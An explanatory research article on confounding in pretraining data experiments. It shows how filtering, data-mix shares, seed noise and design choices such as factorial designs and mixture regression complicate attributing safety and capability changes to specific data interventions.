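# Confounding in pretraining data experiments: separating the effects of simultaneous changes on safety and capability

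## What else changes when pretraining data change

In a pretraining data experiment, researchers train language models on different bodies of text and compare how the models behave. They want to learn how the text affects the model, such as whether removing violent web pages makes it safer or whether adding computer code makes it better at arithmetic. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, describe the controlled form of such an experiment as training from scratch to isolate the effect of a targeted intervention. Isolating an effect is hard because almost any change to a large body of text brings other changes with it. Statisticians call this problem confounding when two or more possible causes change together and the result cannot be attributed to one of them.

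Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage that uses higher-quality or specialised text and that some papers call annealing. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. This complicates the study of pretraining data, because post-training may shrink or increase a difference between two base models.

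The data mix is the share of training tokens that comes from each source, such as web pages, books or code. The token budget is the total number of training tokens, counting repeats. Filtering removes documents or tokens that a word list or classifier flags, and upsampling raises the share of one kind of text. Developers also add synthetic documents, which are texts generated by another language model. Researchers measure capability on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They often measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, where lower is safer.

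### One change to the data is several

If a filter flags 10% of the documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, and the flagged documents are of average length, removing them leaves 90 billion tokens. The experimenter then has to decide what to do about the missing 10 billion.

If training stops at 90 billion tokens, the filtered model gets a tenth less training than the model trained on raw data. It will probably be a little weaker in general, and a weaker model can look safer, since a garbled answer to a harmful request may not count as compliance. The experimenter can instead keep the budget at 100 billion tokens by repeating the remaining documents, so that the model trains on each one 1.11 times on average, but repetition itself affects what a model memorises. Filling the gap with new text keeps both the budget and the repetition rate the same, but the filtered model then trains on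 10 billion tokens that the raw model did not, and any difference in behaviour may come from those.

A control model helps with part of this problem. The experimenter removes a random 10% of documents, fills the gap in the same way, and trains the control on the result. The filtered model is then compared with this control instead of with a model trained on the unfiltered data. Both models have lost the same amount of text, so the difference between them reflects which documents were removed.

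Comparing a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained after random deletion does not show which property of the removed documents mattered. Filtering with a list of violent terms removes crime fiction, court reports and military history along with actual threats, so the filtered corpus has less narrative prose and legal writing. It also has fewer pages from the forums and news sites that carry such text. Filtering therefore changes the topics, styles and sources in the corpus all at once, which random deletion does not do.

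Document order also changes. Training software commonly joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length. For Pythia, a family of open research models, the sequences are 2,049 tokens long, and the software shuffles the documents before cutting. As *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) points out, a new shuffle therefore changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. Deleting a document has a similar but smaller effect because every later cut falls in a different place, so two runs that use the same data apart from the filter differ slightly in nearly every batch.

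Holding the training settings constant does not remove the problem, because the ranking of two datasets can depend on the settings chosen. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a large web corpus, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. At a low learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, DCLM gave better validation loss (the error in predicting held-out text) and a better average score on five benchmarks. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking. They explain that for very small steps, the change in validation loss depends only on how well the gradients from the training text and the validation text align. At larger steps, a curvature term that grows with the square of the learning rate can outweigh this effect.

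The best training settings depend on the data, so using the same settings for every dataset favours some datasets over others. Wang and colleagues recommend training small test models with a very low learning rate. When they did this with a 125-million-parameter model, its ranking of 23 data recipes by validation loss had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from separately tuned models of about a billion parameters. Whether a low learning rate would also preserve a ranking by attack success rate is an open question.

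### Shares that sum to one

The shares of a data mix add up to 100%, so raising the share of one source lowers the share of another. An experiment on data mixes can therefore measure the effect of a source only relative to the text it displaced.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mix holds 70% web text, 20% books and 10% code, and that each percentage point of web text adds 0.2 points to a benchmark score, each point of books 0.6 and each point of code 0.4. One team doubles the share of code to 20% by cutting web text to 60%, and the score rises by 10 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 2 points. Another team doubles it by cutting books to 10%, and the score falls by 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 points. A third team shrinks web text and books in proportion, and the score rises by about 1.1 points. Each team could correctly report its result as "the effect of doubling the code", but the results differ because the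 teams removed different data to make room for it.

More data on mixes of this kind would not isolate the 0.4. Because the shares always sum to 100, adding the same constant to all three contributions moves every model's score by the same amount, which is indistinguishable from a higher baseline. Only the differences between sources (code minus web text, code minus books) can be estimated from the scores. The experimenter can avoid this constraint by adding code without removing any text, but then the token budget grows, and the comparison is between a longer and a shorter training run.

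The description "adding 5% safety documents" is incomplete for a safety experiment unless it also specifies what data those documents replaced. If they replaced low-quality web pages, the new model was trained on fewer of those pages, and that alone might raise its benchmark scores.

### Two changes, four models

The following example uses invented numbers to introduce the remaining terms. A developer filters harmful documents out of the pretraining data and adds synthetic refusals, which are synthetic documents in which an assistant declines a harmful request. Attack success rates after identical post-training are as follows.

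| | No synthetic refusals | Synthetic refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **No filtering** | 40% | 28% |
| **Filtering** | 44% | 20% |

Many developers would train only two of these models, the one on raw data and the one with both changes. They would see attack success fall from 40% to 20% and could correctly claim that the two changes together lowered it by 20 points. *Rewriting History* (2025), a guide to experiments that alter training data, defines the causal effect of a property of the data as the measurable change in behaviour after a controlled intervention. By that definition, the two changes together have a causal effect of −20 points. Confounding becomes a problem when someone credits the fall to the filter, to the refusals, or equally to both. The same two results could occur if the filter caused the whole fall, or if it raised attack success and the refusals more than offset the increase.

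An ablation adds or removes one component and measures the difference. Here, adding and removing give different results. Adding one change at a time to the raw data shows that filtering raises attack success by 4 points (40 to 44) and refusals lower it by 12 (40 to 28). Removing one change at a time from the full package shows that filtering lowers attack success by 8 points (28 to 20) and refusals lower it by 24 (44 to 20). The separate effects sum to −8 points in the first case and −32 in the second, but the full package changes attack success by −20.

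A factorial design trains a model for every combination of the changes under study, which here means all four cells of the table. It allows the developer to calculate two kinds of quantity. The main effect of a change is its effect averaged over the presence and absence of the other change:

- filtering: (+4 − 8) / 2 = −2 points
- synthetic refusals: (−12 − 24) / 2 = −18 points

The interaction is how much the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. Filtering has an effect of +4 points without refusals and −8 with them, so the interaction is −8 − 4 = −12 points. The effect of refusals changes by the same amount when filtering is added, −24 − (−12) = −12. The earlier sums didn't match because the single effects from the raw end add up to −8, which leaves the interaction out, while those from the full end add up to −32, which counts it twice. Correcting for this gives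 −20 in both cases (−8 − 12 and −32 + 12).

With an interaction of this size, the credit that each change receives depends on the order in which the developer adds them.

| Order of addition | Credit to filtering | Credit to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, then refusals | +4 | −24 |
| Refusals, then filtering | −8 | −12 |
| Average over both orders | −2 | −18 |

A paper that builds up its data in steps and reports the gain at each step would print one of the first two rows. Either row is accurate, but a reader who treats the gain at each step as a property of the change itself will conclude that filtering is harmful from the first row and useful from the second.

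Averaging each change's credit over all possible orders gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. The credits always add up to the total, here −20. The Shapley value equals the main effect when there are two changes, but can differ from it when there are three. Three changes can be made in six orders, and a given change comes first in two of them, in the middle in two and last in two. Its Shapley value therefore gives a weight of one third to its effect on its own, one third to its effect on top of both other changes, and one sixth to its effect on top of each single other change. The main effect weights these four effects equally. The two measures differ only if the three changes interact in a way that their pairwise interactions don't explain.

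The Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit among changes, which a developer seldom needs to do. Filtering gets a credit of −2, but it doesn't change attack success by −2 in any pair of models in the table. The relevant effect is −8 for a developer who has already decided to include refusals, and +4 for one who has no refusals and is considering a filter.

Because the data mix has a fixed total, even a complete two-by-two design can confound two changes. Suppose an experiment tests filtering and synthetic refusals, and the refusals replace the filtered documents in the model with both changes but replace ordinary web text in the model with refusals alone. Adding refusals then means a different substitution in each model, and the calculated interaction partly reflects that difference. A cleaner design replaces every filtered document with ordinary text from a reserve, whether or not refusals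 are added, and makes the refusals replace the same ordinary text in both models that include them.

### Why full designs are rare

When an experiment tests every combination of yes-or-no changes, each added change doubles the number of models. Two changes need four models and five need 32, before any repeats. Pretraining takes so much compute that most of these full designs are impractical at a realistic model size. In an experiment on text about AI systems, a single run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours.

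Statisticians have long had a partial remedy, the fractional design, which runs a balanced selection of the combinations. Running fewer combinations has a drawback, which the invented numbers above can illustrate. Suppose a developer uses eight models to test five changes: filtering, synthetic refusals, upsampled encyclopaedias, extra code and rephrased web pages. The eight models cover every combination of the first three changes, and the developer sets the other two by rule. A model gets extra code exactly when it has both filtering and refusals or neither, and rephrased pages exactly when it has both filtering and encyclopaedias or neither.

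Even if the code, the encyclopaedias and the rephrased pages have no effect on safety, the four models with extra code average (40 + 20) / 2 = 30% attack success, and the four without it average (44 + 28) / 2 = 36%. The 6-point difference is half of the interaction between filtering and refusals, but it looks like an effect of the code. This is called aliasing. In this eight-model design, each of the five main effects shares its estimate with at least one interaction between two other changes. Retraining every model with new random seeds would not help, because the design would still pair the code with the same combinations of filtering and refusals.

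Testing a larger fraction of the combinations separates the effects better. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model using 16 of the 32 combinations, those with one, three or all five changes switched on, and ran each twice. This design confounds each main effect only with the interaction among the other four changes, and each two-change interaction only with the interaction among the other three. Researchers usually assume that such high-order interactions are small, though the design cannot confirm it. All five changes were to the model's architecture and training algorithm, not its data, but one result is a real example of the pattern in the invented table. An extra gate on the model's attention layers lowered the loss by 0.019 nats (a unit of prediction error) when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline. Averaged over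 the 16 combinations, its effect was +0.0018 nats, which is within the noise. Someone who had tested the gate only by itself would have kept it for a benefit that mostly disappeared when it was combined with other changes.

The other gains in that experiment were mostly additive, and the interactions were small but recurred in the repeated runs. (Sengupta reports half the interaction defined above, so −12 would appear as −6.) Architecture experiments cannot establish whether changes to the data combine as smoothly. Sengupta could do 32 runs because each model had about 51 million active parameters and was trained on 300 million tokens, but models that small are of little use for measuring refusals.

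### Noise between seeds

Training runs also differ when the experimenter changes nothing, because training starts from random initial weights and presents the text in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much a result varies by chance.

Changing the random seed often has only a modest effect on capability. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was largely stable across seeds. The two exceptions were runs at 410 million parameters whose loss spiked during training and whose final models scored well below the others of that size. An experimenter who trained only one model of that size per data mix could have gotten one of these runs and wrongly attributed the low score to the data. Models with the same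 accuracy also got different questions right, and agreement between seeds on individual questions settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 training runs of a model with about a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of one model of this size ranged over 1.7 percentage points within its last 30 checkpoints (copies saved during training). A one-point loss on this benchmark after filtering could therefore result from stopping training slightly earlier. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more with initial weights (R² of 0.82) and data order (0.86). Researchers can therefore use the spread over late checkpoints,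 which takes almost no extra compute to measure, as a warning that a capability score may be noisy. The paper did not examine safety tests.

Safety scores seem noisier. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety post-training to billion-parameter models pretrained on many data recipes, with several seeds per recipe, and measured how often the models failed to refuse adversarial requests. Estimates of a recipe's average failure rate from a single model had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the differences between recipes. When two recipes were compared using one model each, their order was reversed 23.4% of the time. With three base models per recipe, the standard error fell to 1.99 points.

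These figures can be used to estimate which effects in the hypothetical two-by-two table would be distinguishable from zero if the data were real. With one run per cell, independent errors and a standard error of 3.44 points per run, a main effect also has a standard error of 3.44 points. The interaction has a standard error of 6.9 because it combines the errors of all four cells without averaging them. The −18 for refusals is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the −2 for filtering and the +4 for filtering on its own are not. The interaction of −12 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the conventional threshold of about two. Three runs per cell, twelve in all, would put the interaction at three standard errors but still leave the main effect of filtering indistinguishable from zero. Interactions need more runs than main effects to estimate with the same precision, but without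 them we can't tell whether the effect of one change depends on the other.

In Sengupta's experiment, models with the same seed received identical batches of text, so both sides of every comparison shared some of the randomness. Reusing one seed across the four cells of a data experiment cannot fully achieve this, because changing the data changes the batches.

Some papers try to show robustness by rewording the test prompts or sampling more answers. This is worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much scores vary between models trained with different seeds. Call that variance T, and call the variance from the choice and wording of a single prompt P. A score from one trained model on n prompts has an error variance of roughly T + P/n. Adding prompts and wordings shrinks P/n towards zero but doesn't change T, because every prompt goes to the same set of weights. The resulting narrow interval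 describes that one model, while the paper's claim is usually about the data. In a capability example from Heineman and colleagues, a 300-question sample of ARC Easy varied less between checkpoints than AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions.

Rerunning only the later stages is insufficient for a similar reason. All reruns from one base model share the same chance effects from its pretraining, so their spread doesn't show how a second pretraining run on the same text would have turned out. The reruns do capture real variation from the later stages. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuning runs of the same small model on the same data, with different seeds, produced harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

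A handful of full reruns gives only a rough estimate of the noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning experiment, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Estimating the noise from smaller models is risky because they may overstate the noise at full size, at least in next-token predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Nobody has repeated a large pretraining run often enough to check this for refusals, because such runs take so much compute. A 7-billion-parameter run in one earlier seed study took about 15,000 hours on A100 processors, according to Chang and colleagues,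 whose own largest models have a billion parameters.

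## Source mixes: comparing released models and training many small ones

A full factorial design at a realistic model size is beyond most budgets, so researchers study data mixes in two cheaper ways. One is to compare released models, which are often large enough for safety tests but differ in nearly everything, not just their data. The other is to train many small models and vary only the data, though many of these models are too weak for researchers to learn much from their refusals.

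### Attributing a safety score to a filter

Beam, a language model whose weights anyone can download, illustrates the difficulty with finished models. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any given token, and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. On the company's own safety tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection filtered the pretraining data partly for safety, which raises the question of how much of the 88.9% is due to the filter.

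Beam's safety filter seems to have been narrow. Reflection removed duplicates and near-duplicates to limit memorisation, removed or redacted personal data, and removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content. It plans to add detection of individual harms, so Beam's filter probably left in most text about topics such as weapons.

Other steps changed the corpus far more. Reflection sorted its web text, excluding non-English text, into four domains (mathematics, code, science and general English) totalling 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut this to 52.7 trillion, rule-based quality filters then cut it to 19.5 trillion, and trained classifiers to 9.7 trillion. These steps targeted redundancy and quality, but they very likely also changed the share of harmful text, in an unknown direction. Quality filters can sharply change the mix of topics. The standard rules for web text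 would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in Beam's curated technical web data, so Reflection wrote separate rules for each domain.

Post-training added further changes. Reflection trained two models from the same midtrained checkpoint, an agentic teacher for coding and reasoning and an alignment teacher for safety and conversation, then merged them into a single student. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of the teacher responsible for that kind of task, which for safety prompts is always the alignment teacher. Reflection reported that reinforcement learning raised the alignment teacher's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the two stages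 together raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. These figures cover whole stages, so they don't isolate the effect of the safety tasks. Those tasks had a weight of only 5% in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, and the other 95% may also have affected how readily it refused.

We therefore can't attribute any of the 88.9% to the filter. Doing so would require a second model, pretrained without the filter and given the same post-training, and Reflection doesn't report one of any size in its account of its safety training.

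Comparing Beam with other open-weight models does not help, because they differ from it in size, data and post-training. Size alone can matter a good deal. When Reflection enlarged an early alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the training data or recipe, the teacher's refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

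For capability, Reflection did run the controlled comparisons that are missing for safety. It tested each proposed change to the data on a "ladder" of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters and computed a compute efficiency:

CE = (compute the baseline would need to reach the new loss) / (compute actually used)

Reflection compared quality classifiers by changing only the classifier that ranked the documents, keeping the English web corpus and the repetition schedule fixed. Its own classifier had a compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to a widely used open one, meaning that the recipe with the open classifier would have needed 35% more compute to reach the same validation loss. Reflection treated changes of less than 5% as noise. It also measured the loss on code and scientific text, where it expected no change because only the English web data differed.

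From time to time, Reflection combined many proposals and trained the next larger model on the ladder as a new baseline. Researchers can use such a run to check whether gains measured separately add up, but not to tell which changes interfere with each other. The new baseline therefore has the same attribution problem as the finished model, on a smaller scale.

### Regressions across released models

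A large collection of released models allows comparisons between source mixes, since some developers use a lot of code and others very little. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers recorded its size, number of training tokens, architectural details, and the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text in its data. Many developers do not publish these shares, so the researchers also had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and classified the results. Where the true mix was known, the share of web-like text in these samples correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in the training data.

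They then trained decision-tree regressors to predict a model's benchmark scores. One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens, and the other could also use the remaining features. The extra features reduced the average prediction error on all 12 benchmarks, from about 3% on MathQA (mathematics questions) to 28% on Lambada (supplying the last word of a passage), where the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. Models with more code in their data tended to do better at programming and worse at commonsense and language tasks, and 15–25% code was a reasonable compromise. Models that generated more web-like text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to a safety test, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions.

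Better prediction does not make these associations causal. Developers choose a data mix along with everything else about a model. Suppose every model with more than 15% code came out after 2022, and every model released after 2022 also used carefully deduplicated text. A regressor could then predict the scores equally well from the code, the deduplication or the release date. Adding more models that follow the same pattern would make the predictions more precise without separating their effects.

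The developer is also a confounder. Models from one laboratory often share a tokenizer, a learning rate schedule and in-house filters, few of which are among the recorded features. The data shares can then identify the model family. If the regressor is fitted on a laboratory's 7-billion-parameter model and tested on the 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, it can use their shared 12% code to predict well, even if the code had no effect. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, that popular recipes change over time, that developers are selective about which models they release as open weights, and that details of optimisation may be missing. They interpreted their regressors with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by Shapley value but cannot separate features that always rise and fall together.

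They also tested two of the associations experimentally by training new models with 460 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. The results broadly supported the finding about code but were mixed for web text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA followed the expected trend, but a loss-based measure was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. The researchers had adopted loss-based measures because differences in accuracy might not be significant in models this small. The web text association, which is the one closest to safety, therefore has the weaker experimental support. All 92 models in this study were base models. A similar regression on attack success rates would have to use post-trained models, which would add a confounder because developers differ in their post-training at least as much as in their data.

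### Changing one step at a time

Researchers can instead build the corpus themselves and change one thing at a time. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues did this at NVIDIA for the main steps of corpus construction in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), using more than two trillion tokens of English, multilingual and code data. To test cleaning, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of raw text, another on deduplicated text and a third on text that they had deduplicated and then filtered for quality. Average accuracy on a set of English benchmarks rose from 57.18 to 58.93 with deduplication, and to 59.50 when they added quality filtering.

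Deduplication includes a choice about which copy to keep. When the researchers kept the copy from the most recent source, accuracy was 58.93, the same figure as in the main comparison. Keeping the copy from the oldest source gave 60.47, a difference of 1.54 points, almost as large as the 1.75 points credited to deduplication itself. The gain of 0.57 from quality filtering was measured on text that had already been deduplicated, and the gain on raw text might have been larger or smaller.

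The experiments on toxicity are the most relevant to safety, although they measured only capability. The researchers trained classifiers to label web documents by quality, toxicity, domain and type of speech, and used the labels to set sampling weights. For each kind of label, they grouped documents either within each existing source or across the whole corpus. Without labels, the average accuracy was 56.81.

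| Labels used to set the weights | Groups within each source | Groups across the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 57.88 | 57.19 |
| Domain | 57.34 | 57.45 |
| Type of speech | 56.69 | 57.31 |
| Toxicity | 53.62 | 54.99 |

Weighting by toxicity lowered scores by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Parmar and colleagues' survey of web text suggests a plausible explanation. Documents on sensitive subjects, mostly news reports on topics such as war and protest, often get high toxicity scores, yet the sensitive-subjects domain had the third-highest proportion of high-quality documents. Selecting against toxicity therefore also selects against some good writing, even when the experimenter changes nothing else.

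Another experiment in the same study seems to avoid this loss of accuracy, but it changed toxicity and quality together. The researchers used a method that selects documents whose word patterns resemble a target set. With Wikipedia and books as the target, accuracy was 55.35, against 54.90 without selection. With documents of low toxicity and high quality as the target, it was 55.63, and they conclude that selection for low toxicity need not reduce accuracy. The result supports this only for the two criteria combined, because they did not report a target set chosen only for low toxicity or one chosen only for high quality. Since quality labels raised accuracy in the weighting experiment and toxicity labels lowered it, the quality requirement may have offset a loss from the toxicity requirement.

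One-step ablations of this kind are much easier to interpret than comparisons of released models, but they use compute inefficiently because each new model tests one change against one fixed background. The main results include a single score per condition and no estimate of seed noise, so small gains, such as the 0.14 points from a first attempt at document selection, could be due to chance.

### Drawing all the shares at random

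Mixture regression varies every source at once. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, drew random shares for 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of training text. They trained 512 models of only one million parameters, each with its own mix and a budget of one billion tokens. For each model they recorded the loss on held-out web text, and then they fitted a function from the shares to the loss. The simplest version is linear:

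y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ωₙxₙ + ε

Here y is the loss, xᵢ is the share of source i, ωᵢ is the coefficient of that source and ε is noise.

The paper illustrates the method with three sources: Hacker News (a discussion forum), GitHub (code) and PhilPapers (philosophy papers). The target is the loss on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The losses below are invented and free of noise.

| Model | Hacker News | GitHub | PhilPapers | Loss |
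|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.16 |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 3.00 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.64 |

Because the shares sum to one, the PhilPapers share follows from the other two and can drop out of the formula. With h for the Hacker News share and g for the GitHub share, the function becomes y = a + bh + cg. Between models 1 and 2, 40 points move from Hacker News to GitHub and the loss falls by 0.16, so c − b = −0.4. Between models 1 and 3, h falls by 0.3, g falls by 0.2 and the loss rises by 0.48, so −0.3b − 0.2c = 0.48. Solving the two equations gives b = −0.8 and c = −1.2, and model 1 then gives a = 4.0:

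y = 4.0 − 0.8h − 1.2g

Each coefficient gives the change in loss when another source replaces part of the PhilPapers share. Replacing 10 percentage points of PhilPapers with GitHub lowers the loss by 0.12, and replacing them with Hacker News lowers it by 0.08. The function also predicts a loss of 3.20 for a mix of 40% Hacker News, 40% GitHub and 20% PhilPapers, though nobody has trained a model on that mix.

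Models 1 and 3 differ in all three shares, but this doesn't confound the estimate. The regression includes all the shares, so it can separate their effects as long as they don't always move together. Confounding would come from something outside the formula that varies with the shares, and drawing the shares at random prevents this. Among released models, the laboratory that chose 20% code also chose the learning rate, the filters and the release date. In a mixture regression, the shares are drawn independently of the initial weights and the hardware, so models with a lot of GitHub text will on average resemble models with little of it in everything except the data mix. The shares must still add up to 100%, so the coefficients describe the effect of swapping one source for another.

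A linear function always puts the best mix at an extreme, here 100% GitHub with a predicted loss of 2.80. Real sources can complement each other, and a more flexible function can represent this. Adding a term −hg to the formula would make the best mix 30% Hacker News and 70% GitHub, with a predicted loss of 2.71. The extra term is an interaction, as in the two-by-two table for filtering and refusals. Liu, Zheng and colleagues used an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent curves and interactions. Its predicted ranking of unseen mixes had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking, compared with 0.90 for the linear function. They also cite mixing laws, explicit formulas relating the mix to the loss, which Ye and colleagues and Ge and colleagues proposed in 2024.

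Once fitted, the function can score a million candidate mixes in under ten seconds on an ordinary processor. The researchers averaged the 100 mixes with the best predictions and trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of the resulting mix. It performed best among 64 models of that size trained on different mixes. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the compute needed for one of the large ones. Web text had a stronger positive correlation with benchmark performance than Wikipedia, which developers have often upsampled because they considered it high quality.

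### From small models to larger ones

Mixture regression assumes that the ranking of mixes from best to worst stays the same as models grow, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues call rank invariance. Their evidence is strong within the range they tested. A function fitted to the million-parameter models predicted the ranking of mixes for 64 models with one billion parameters each, with a correlation of 0.97. However, they ranked the mixes by loss on one kind of web text, and rankings by benchmark score are less consistent.

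*DataDecide* (2025) tests the assumption on benchmarks and across whole corpora. Because released models differ in data, optimiser and modelling decisions at the same time, the researchers trained their own models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens each. They then checked how accurately small models predict which corpora give better results at the largest size on ten tasks. The results vary widely by task. Predicting the order of corpora takes much less compute on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, than on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. On SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, prediction is difficult at every size.

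The trouble with SocialIQA in *RegMix* may come from its narrow range of scores. The 64 large models scored between 32.4 and 33.9 on it, compared with 33.0 to 43.4 on HellaSwag. If the data mix barely affects scores on a task, noise will determine most of the ranking. A safety test on which small models all fail, or all refuse, would have the same problem.

*DataDecide* controls for architecture and training procedure and compares complete corpora. It can therefore show which of two corpora is better, but not which ingredient made it better.

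Reflection found a case where the best choice did change with model size. It divided English web text into 20 quality tiers, kept only the top few and repeated them as needed to fill a fixed budget. The smallest models on the ladder did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, so tuning the filter on the smallest models would have discarded text that was useful to larger ones. Reflection kept nine tiers for Beam itself. The experiment varies filtering and mixing together, since filtering out a tier sets its share to zero.

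Repetition can also change rankings. Suppose a source holds 100 million tokens and gets a 5% share of the mix. A small model's run of one billion tokens uses half of the source once, while a larger model's run of 25 billion tokens goes through the whole source 12.5 times. Reflection dealt with this by shrinking the data available to each small model in proportion to its token budget, so that small and large models went through each source about equally often.

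### Safety as the target of a mixture regression

None of these mixture experiments used refusals or attack success as the target. *RegMix* predicted loss and capability scores, Parmar and colleagues measured only capability, and Liu, Bertsch and colleagues say they did not focus on safety. Chang and colleagues compared pretraining recipes by their refusals, but variation between random seeds made the comparison less clear.

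The same method would work for safety data. A developer could treat web text that a safety filter flags, web text that it doesn't flag, and synthetic refusals as three separate sources. The developer would draw the shares of flagged text and refusals independently, let unflagged text make up the rest, give every model the same post-training, and fit a function to the attack success rates. Adding flagged text or refusals would then always displace unflagged text, which avoids the inconsistent substitutions that can spoil a two-by-two design.

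Million-parameter models would be useless for this because they can't follow a harmful request or meaningfully refuse one. The models would need to be large enough to show the behaviour, and even then the result might not hold at full size, because the effect of filtering may grow with model size. Billion-parameter models are a possible compromise, and *RegMix* used 64 of them just to check its predictions.

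Suppose that the noise per model is 3.44 percentage points, as Chang and colleagues measured, and that the shares of flagged text and refusals each vary across 64 such models with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects are linear, the estimated effect of a 10-point change in one share has a standard error of roughly 10 × 3.44 / (√64 × 5) = 0.86 points. Dividing the models into two groups of 32 whose shares differ by 10 points would give the same precision, but for that share alone. Drawing both shares at random gives this precision for each of them from the same 64 models. It also estimates their interaction, with a standard error of about 1.7 points when both shares change by 10 points, compared with 6.9 for a two-by-two design with one run per cell.

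## Adding toxic text: toxicity, source and corpus size

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data so that models will write less of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation, to filtered web text. These models wrote more toxic text than a model trained without the posts, but less after the researchers applied a detoxification technique to all the models. Only one source varied, so the experiment is simpler than a comparison of whole data mixes. It is still unclear whether the toxicity of the posts caused the result, because the posts differed from the web text in other ways and made the corpus larger.

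Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on six corpora. Each corpus held the same amount of C4, a public collection of filtered web pages, while the share of 4chan posts rose across the corpora from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models per corpus with different seeds, and each run finished within 12 hours on 16 H100 processors.

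The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two toxicity test sets. ToxiGen contains benign and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates how toxic a text is, rated the continuations from 0 to 100.

Without detoxification, the models' toxicity rose with the share of 4chan posts, up to a share of 20%. The model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored 49.5 on ToxiGen and 46.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts, against 41.4 and 31.2 for the model trained on C4 alone. General capability changed little, and mean accuracy over eight benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every corpus. The models also became better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts rose.

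### Probing and steering

Li and colleagues expected toxic text to help because of how a network stores concepts. As a model reads, its layers produce activations, which are long lists of numbers, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

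Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length one. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. In a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones. As the researchers gave the model more examples of the rare features, the entanglement of those features fell towards the common features' average. C4 contains little toxic text, so a model trained on it might also store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts.

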